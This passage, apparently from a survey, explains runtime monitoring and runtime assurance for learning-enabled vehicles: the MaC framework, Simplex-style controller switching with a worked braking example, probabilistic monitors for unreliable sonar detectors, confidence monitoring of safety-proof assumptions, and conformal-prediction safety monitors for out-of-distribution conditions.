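This holds whenever sending a message takes more than about twice as long as a checking step. The measurements confirmed that the mixed arrangement had less overhead than the asynchronous one, but they were too noisy to test the model's predictions where the differences were small, such as between the mixed and fully synchronous arrangements. The method also requires engineers to know in advance how often each kind of event occurs, and the 2019 version handles only monitors that form a single chain.

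## How did this work feed the runtime assurance of learning-enabled systems?

A synchronous monitor can block a faulty command, but it can't prevent a crash if the vehicle is already too close to a wall to stop. Kim and colleagues proposed in 1999 that an alarm should warn of danger before a disaster happens, but such an alarm still relies on a human operator to react. Kannan and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that the operator may be too slow, may not understand the situation or may not have the right access to the system.

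MaC was originally meant to check, during operation, requirements that were too hard to verify beforehand. But if the requirement is that a vehicle never hits a wall, this check detects a violation only after the crash. The monitor has to predict the violation early enough for an automatic response to prevent it.

### Switching while recovery is still possible

Aerospace engineers had been working on this problem independently of MaC. In their 2013 study for the US Air Force, Clark and colleagues credit Barron Associates and Lockheed Martin with the original concept of runtime assurance, which was already considered a key technology by 2002. The engineers wanted to use advanced flight control software that was too complex to verify fully. As in the similar Simplex architecture from Carnegie Mellon University, a monitor predicts when the advanced controller will cross a set boundary, in time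 to switch to a simpler controller. Clark and colleagues mention MaC only as one of several monitoring tools that can trigger a recovery routine.

Lee and Sokolsky wrote the study's chapter on monitoring and switching. They distinguished *assurance properties*, which must stay true, from *monitoring properties*, which must fail first to give warning. If the assurance property is "the vehicle never hits a wall", the monitoring property could be "the vehicle still has room to stop". The monitoring property should fail only when a crash is imminent, or the system will switch controllers unnecessarily. Some assurance properties can't be monitored directly. Stability, for example, concerns future behaviour, while a monitor observes only the past. Lee and Sokolsky knew of no general technique for deriving a monitoring property from an assurance property.

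In another chapter, George Pappas and Ratnesh Kumar gave a precise rule for switching between two controllers. Let *B* be the set of states from which the safety controller can bring the system to safety and keep it there. Let *T* be the reaction time, which is the delay between recognising that a switch is necessary and carrying it out. Finally, let *A*(*x*, *T*) be the set of all states the system could reach from its current state *x* within that time under the advanced controller. The advanced controller may stay in charge only while

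*A*(*x*, *T*) ⊂ *B*

In other words, the safety controller must still be able to recover from every state the system could reach before the switch takes effect.

Suppose a vehicle is travelling towards a wall at 20 metres per second, and its safety controller can brake at 5 metres per second squared. It needs 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. The reaction time is half a second, during which the advanced controller could accelerate by up to 2 metres per second squared. In the worst case, the vehicle travels another 10.25 metres and reaches 21 metres per second, from which it needs 44.1 metres to stop. The monitor must therefore request the switch while the wall is still at least 54.35 metres away. If it waited until the wall was 40 metres away, the vehicle would have only 30 metres left for braking even at constant speed, and would hit the wall at 10 metres per second.

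This calculation uses the limits of the motor and brakes but not the way the advanced controller makes decisions, so the controller could be a neural network. But it requires an accurate model of the vehicle. On a wet road, the brakes might slow it at only 3 metres per second squared, and 54.35 metres would be too short. The set of reachable states is also hard to calculate for more realistic systems, so engineers usually have to approximate it. An approximation that includes too many states is safe but makes the system switch too early.

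The rule also requires a switch whenever a monitor detects a fault in the advanced controller itself. Lee and Sokolsky warned that a fixed response may not suit every cause. For instance, a message queue may grow too long because the sender is too fast or because the receiver is too slow. These causes need different remedies, but a monitor that checks only the queue's length can't distinguish between them.

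An industry paper, Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020), also cites the study, alongside a standard for safely limiting the flight behaviour of unmanned aircraft with complex functions. The paper includes learned components among these functions.

### Proofs that rest on assumptions

A *learning-enabled component* is a part of a system whose behaviour was learned from data, such as a neural network that finds obstacles in sonar images. Such components create a problem for the switching rule, because the monitor depends on accurate information about the system's current state. If a network overestimates the distance to a wall, both the controller and the monitor can end up using the wrong distance.

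Lee led a project on learning-enabled systems under Assured Autonomy, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. According to the project's web page, Penn Engineering's *Integrated Static and Dynamic Approaches to High-Assurance for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, engineers prove before deployment that a vehicle is safe under certain assumptions, and monitors check during operation whether those assumptions still hold. For the proofs, the team built Verisig, a tool that translates a neural-network controller into the same mathematical form as the model of the vehicle's motion. A second tool then calculates which states the combined system can reach.

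In their 2019 retrospective, Kannan and colleagues state that Assured Autonomy funded "recent extensions of our monitoring and checking approach", and they give the same contract number as the project page, FA8750-18-C-0090. MaC's developers therefore saw at least part of the project's work as a continuation of MaC. They don't specify which part, and their statement doesn't show that the project reused Java-MaC.

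Some assumptions, such as a limit on how often another component sends messages, are easy to express in a language like MEDL. Others are statistical, such as the common assumption that inputs in operation come from the same distribution as the training data. One unusual sonar image doesn't refute this assumption, since the training data may have contained a few such images too. A monitor has to judge whether a series of inputs differs from the training data by more than chance would explain. According to Penn Engineering, choosing the right statistical test takes considerable expertise, so the team worked on tools to identify the assumptions and generate suitable monitors. Kannan and colleagues noted that statistical monitoring still lacked the formal foundations of logic-based monitoring, including a theory of what it can detect.

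### Monitoring with unreliable detectors

A monitor may have to check a precise requirement using imprecise observations. *Compositional Probabilistic Analysis of Temporal Properties Over Stochastic Detectors* (Ruchkin, Sokolsky and colleagues, 2020) considers an underwater vehicle that inspects a pipeline with sonar. At regular intervals, a detector reports that the pipeline is visible, that it is not, or that the evidence is insufficient. The monitor raises an alarm if the vehicle loses the pipeline and doesn't find it again within a set time. A false alarm sends a ship to recover the vehicle unnecessarily. After a missed alarm, the vehicle may stray into an area where surfacing is dangerous, such as near a busy port.

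The researchers wanted to estimate how often such a monitor would be wrong before anyone had built it. Their method has three steps:

1. An engineer writes the monitor as a temporal logic formula over the detector's reports.
2. Software rewrites the monitor's error rate in terms of the detector's error rates, using the rules of probability and the engineer's assumptions about which errors are independent.
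3. The engineer estimates the detector's error rates from recordings in which the true answer is known, and the software inserts them into the result.

Suppose the detector reports once a second, the time limit is ten seconds and the detector never gives the "insufficient evidence" answer. The monitor then raises an alarm only after 11 reports in a row that the pipeline is not visible. If the pipeline really is lost and the detector wrongly reports it with probability *p* each time, the probability of a missed alarm is

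1 − (1 − *p*)¹¹

A detector that is wrong 10% of the time would make the monitor miss 69% of losses, and one that is wrong 1% of the time would make it miss about 10%. (Ruchkin and colleagues give 65% and 9.6%, which correspond to ten reports instead of eleven.) They had not expected the monitor to perform so poorly. They suggested improving the detector, and also changing the requirement so that a single wrong report matters less, for example by treating the pipeline as lost if it is out of view for two seconds out of three.

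They tested the method on 73 simulated missions totalling 7.7 hours. Its estimates were about as accurate as those from counting the monitor's own errors, with a typical error of 0.015 compared with 0.013. With little data, it was more accurate, because the recordings contained more individual moments without a pipeline in view than losses long enough to justify an alarm.

The formula assumes that each error is independent of the previous ones, but murky water could cause many errors in a row. When the researchers made errors persist strongly, the method overestimated the rate of missed alarms by more than 0.1. That mistake is cautious for this monitor but may not be for others. The researchers also generated the detector's errors artificially and left out the "insufficient evidence" answer, so the trial did not test real sonar or all three answers.

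The method keeps MaC's division between defining events and checking properties. The detector plays the role of PEDL, and the formula plays the role of MEDL. The 2020 paper doesn't cite MaC for this division. Kannan and colleagues made the connection, writing that the division is even more useful when event detection relies on statistics, because the property can still be checked with ordinary logic.

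The work on learning-enabled systems dropped MaC's assumption that observations are exact. Java-MaC's probes report every change, whereas a sonar detector can miss a change or report one that never happened. MaC's logic and the newer one both have a third truth value and combine it with "and" and "or" in the same way, but it usually means that a variable doesn't exist yet in MaC and that the detector's result is inconclusive in the newer logic.

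### Confidence instead of a verdict

The same group applied this approach to the assumptions behind a safety proof. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues used an underwater vehicle as their example in the position paper *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*. The vehicle had to follow a pipeline and avoid obstacles. They had verified a model of the vehicle with Verisig, but the network that located the pipeline was too complex to include, so they assumed that its errors stayed within a certain limit.

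Their analysis listed six assumptions:

- **A1:** The vehicle is in a state that the proof covers.
- **A2:** It moves as the model predicts.
- **A3:** The measured distance to an obstacle is accurate enough.
- **A4:** The measured distance and direction to the pipeline are accurate enough.
- **A5:** The detector misses no obstacles.
- **A6:** The detector reports no obstacles that aren't there.

Requiring all six at all times would be too strict. If the detector reports an obstacle, it can't be missing one at that moment in the sense of A5. If it reports none, A3 and A6 don't matter. The proof therefore applies when

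(no obstacle reported ∧ A1 ∧ A2 ∧ A4 ∧ A5) ∨ (obstacle reported ∧ A1 ∧ A2 ∧ A3 ∧ A4 ∧ A6)

where ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". The formula printed in the paper has A5 and A6 the other way round, which contradicts the paper's own explanation and is presumably a slip.

A monitor can't check most of these assumptions exactly. A3, for example, relates the measured distance to the true distance, which the vehicle doesn't know. Each monitor therefore estimates the probability that its assumption holds, and another monitor combines the estimates according to the formula. If the estimates are accurate, the result is a lower bound on the probability that the vehicle is safe, because the proof guarantees safety whenever the assumptions hold. The vehicle may also be safe when they don't, for instance if a current pushes it off its predicted course but not towards an obstacle.

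The estimates can't simply be multiplied, because the assumptions may not be independent. If two assumptions each hold with a probability of 90%, the probability that both hold is 81% if they are independent, 90% if they always fail together, and 80% if they never fail together. With five assumptions at 95% each, the probability that all of them hold can be anywhere from 75% to 95%. Murky water can affect several measurements at once, so the designer has to find out how the failures are related.

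Ruchkin and colleagues had not yet implemented the full plan, but the group later did. In two case studies, the combined monitors gave more accurate probabilities than the individual ones and predicted safety violations.

The position paper left open how a vehicle should respond when confidence falls. In MaC's pendulum trial, the response was simple because a violation meant the experimental controller was at fault and the safety controller should take over. A drop in confidence from 95% to 70% doesn't identify a cause, and someone has to decide how low confidence may fall before the vehicle abandons its mission. Ruchkin and colleagues suggested that the separate assumption monitors could help locate the problem.

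### Predicting violations on unfamiliar inputs

Many monitors for learned components raise an alarm when the inputs no longer resemble the training data. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (Lin, Dutta and colleagues, 2025), which Lee and Sokolsky co-wrote, argued that this is often the wrong test. The team trained a small neural network to balance a simulated pole on a cart, then changed gravity and the pole's length and mass. In many settings, the movements became very unlike those in training but the network still kept the pole upright, so an alarm about unfamiliar inputs would have been correct but unnecessary.

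Their monitor predicts whether the system is about to violate its safety requirement. A learned model first predicts the system's movements over a short period. The monitor then calculates a safety margin, called the robustness value. In the cart example, for 20 steps the pole had to lean less than 12 degrees and the cart had to stay within 2.4 units of the centre. If the predicted maximums are 9 degrees and 1.9 units, the margins are 3 and 0.5, and the robustness value is the smaller of the two, 0.5. A negative value means that the monitor predicts a violation.

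Since the prediction may be wrong, the monitor calculates a range that should contain the true value with a chosen probability. If the range extends below zero, a violation is possible even though the prediction itself looks safe. Earlier methods assumed that operating conditions matched the training data or differed only by a limited amount. Lin and colleagues used *adaptive conformal prediction*, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021 and which needs no such assumption. It adjusts the range after each step with the rule

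δₜ₊₁ = δₜ + γ(δ − *e*ₜ)

Here δ is the target error rate, and δₜ is the current setting, with lower settings giving wider ranges. The error *e*ₜ is 1 if the latest range missed the true value and 0 if it didn't, and γ controls how fast the setting changes. With a target of 0.1 and γ = 0.05, each miss lowers the setting by 0.045 and each success raises it by 0.005. One miss therefore cancels nine successes, which pushes the long-run error rate towards one in ten whatever the inputs are.

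This guarantee covers only the average over time. With the same numbers and a starting setting of 0.1, the error rate after 1,000 steps is guaranteed to be within 1.9 percentage points of the target, but after 100 steps it could be up to 19 points away. The errors could also fall in the few seconds before a collision, when they do the most harm.

Wider ranges catch more violations but also cause more false alarms. To reduce false alarms, Lin and colleagues let the system learn additional prediction models for new conditions and choose among them during operation. They tested the monitor in simulation on a small race car among fixed obstacles and on another race car among moving ones. It predicted a high share of collisions in good time, even in unfamiliar conditions, and the additional models reduced false alarms.

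However, Lin and colleagues assumed that the monitor had error-free information about the map, the obstacles and the car's state. They did this to separate safety monitoring from perception, which was the main difficulty for the underwater vehicle, but a real car would have both problems at once.

In *Monitor and Recover* (April 2025), Lin and Lee proposed this approach as a direction for the field. They wrote that the monitor still needed to become more computationally efficient before it could run in real time. They also criticised systems that stop making decisions when inputs look unfamiliar, because inaction can be dangerous when no human is there to take over.

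Lin and Lee's alternative keeps MaC's link between monitoring and response, but changes the response. The system alters the incoming data to make it more like the training data, so that the learned component can keep working instead of handing control to a trusted controller. In their example, a second learned program chooses a series of image corrections, such as removing noise or adjusting contrast. This partly restored the accuracy of image classifiers affected by bad weather or corrupted images. They had tested it only on classifiers, not on a moving vehicle, and unlike a Simplex safety controller, it comes with no proof that the system will be safe afterwards.
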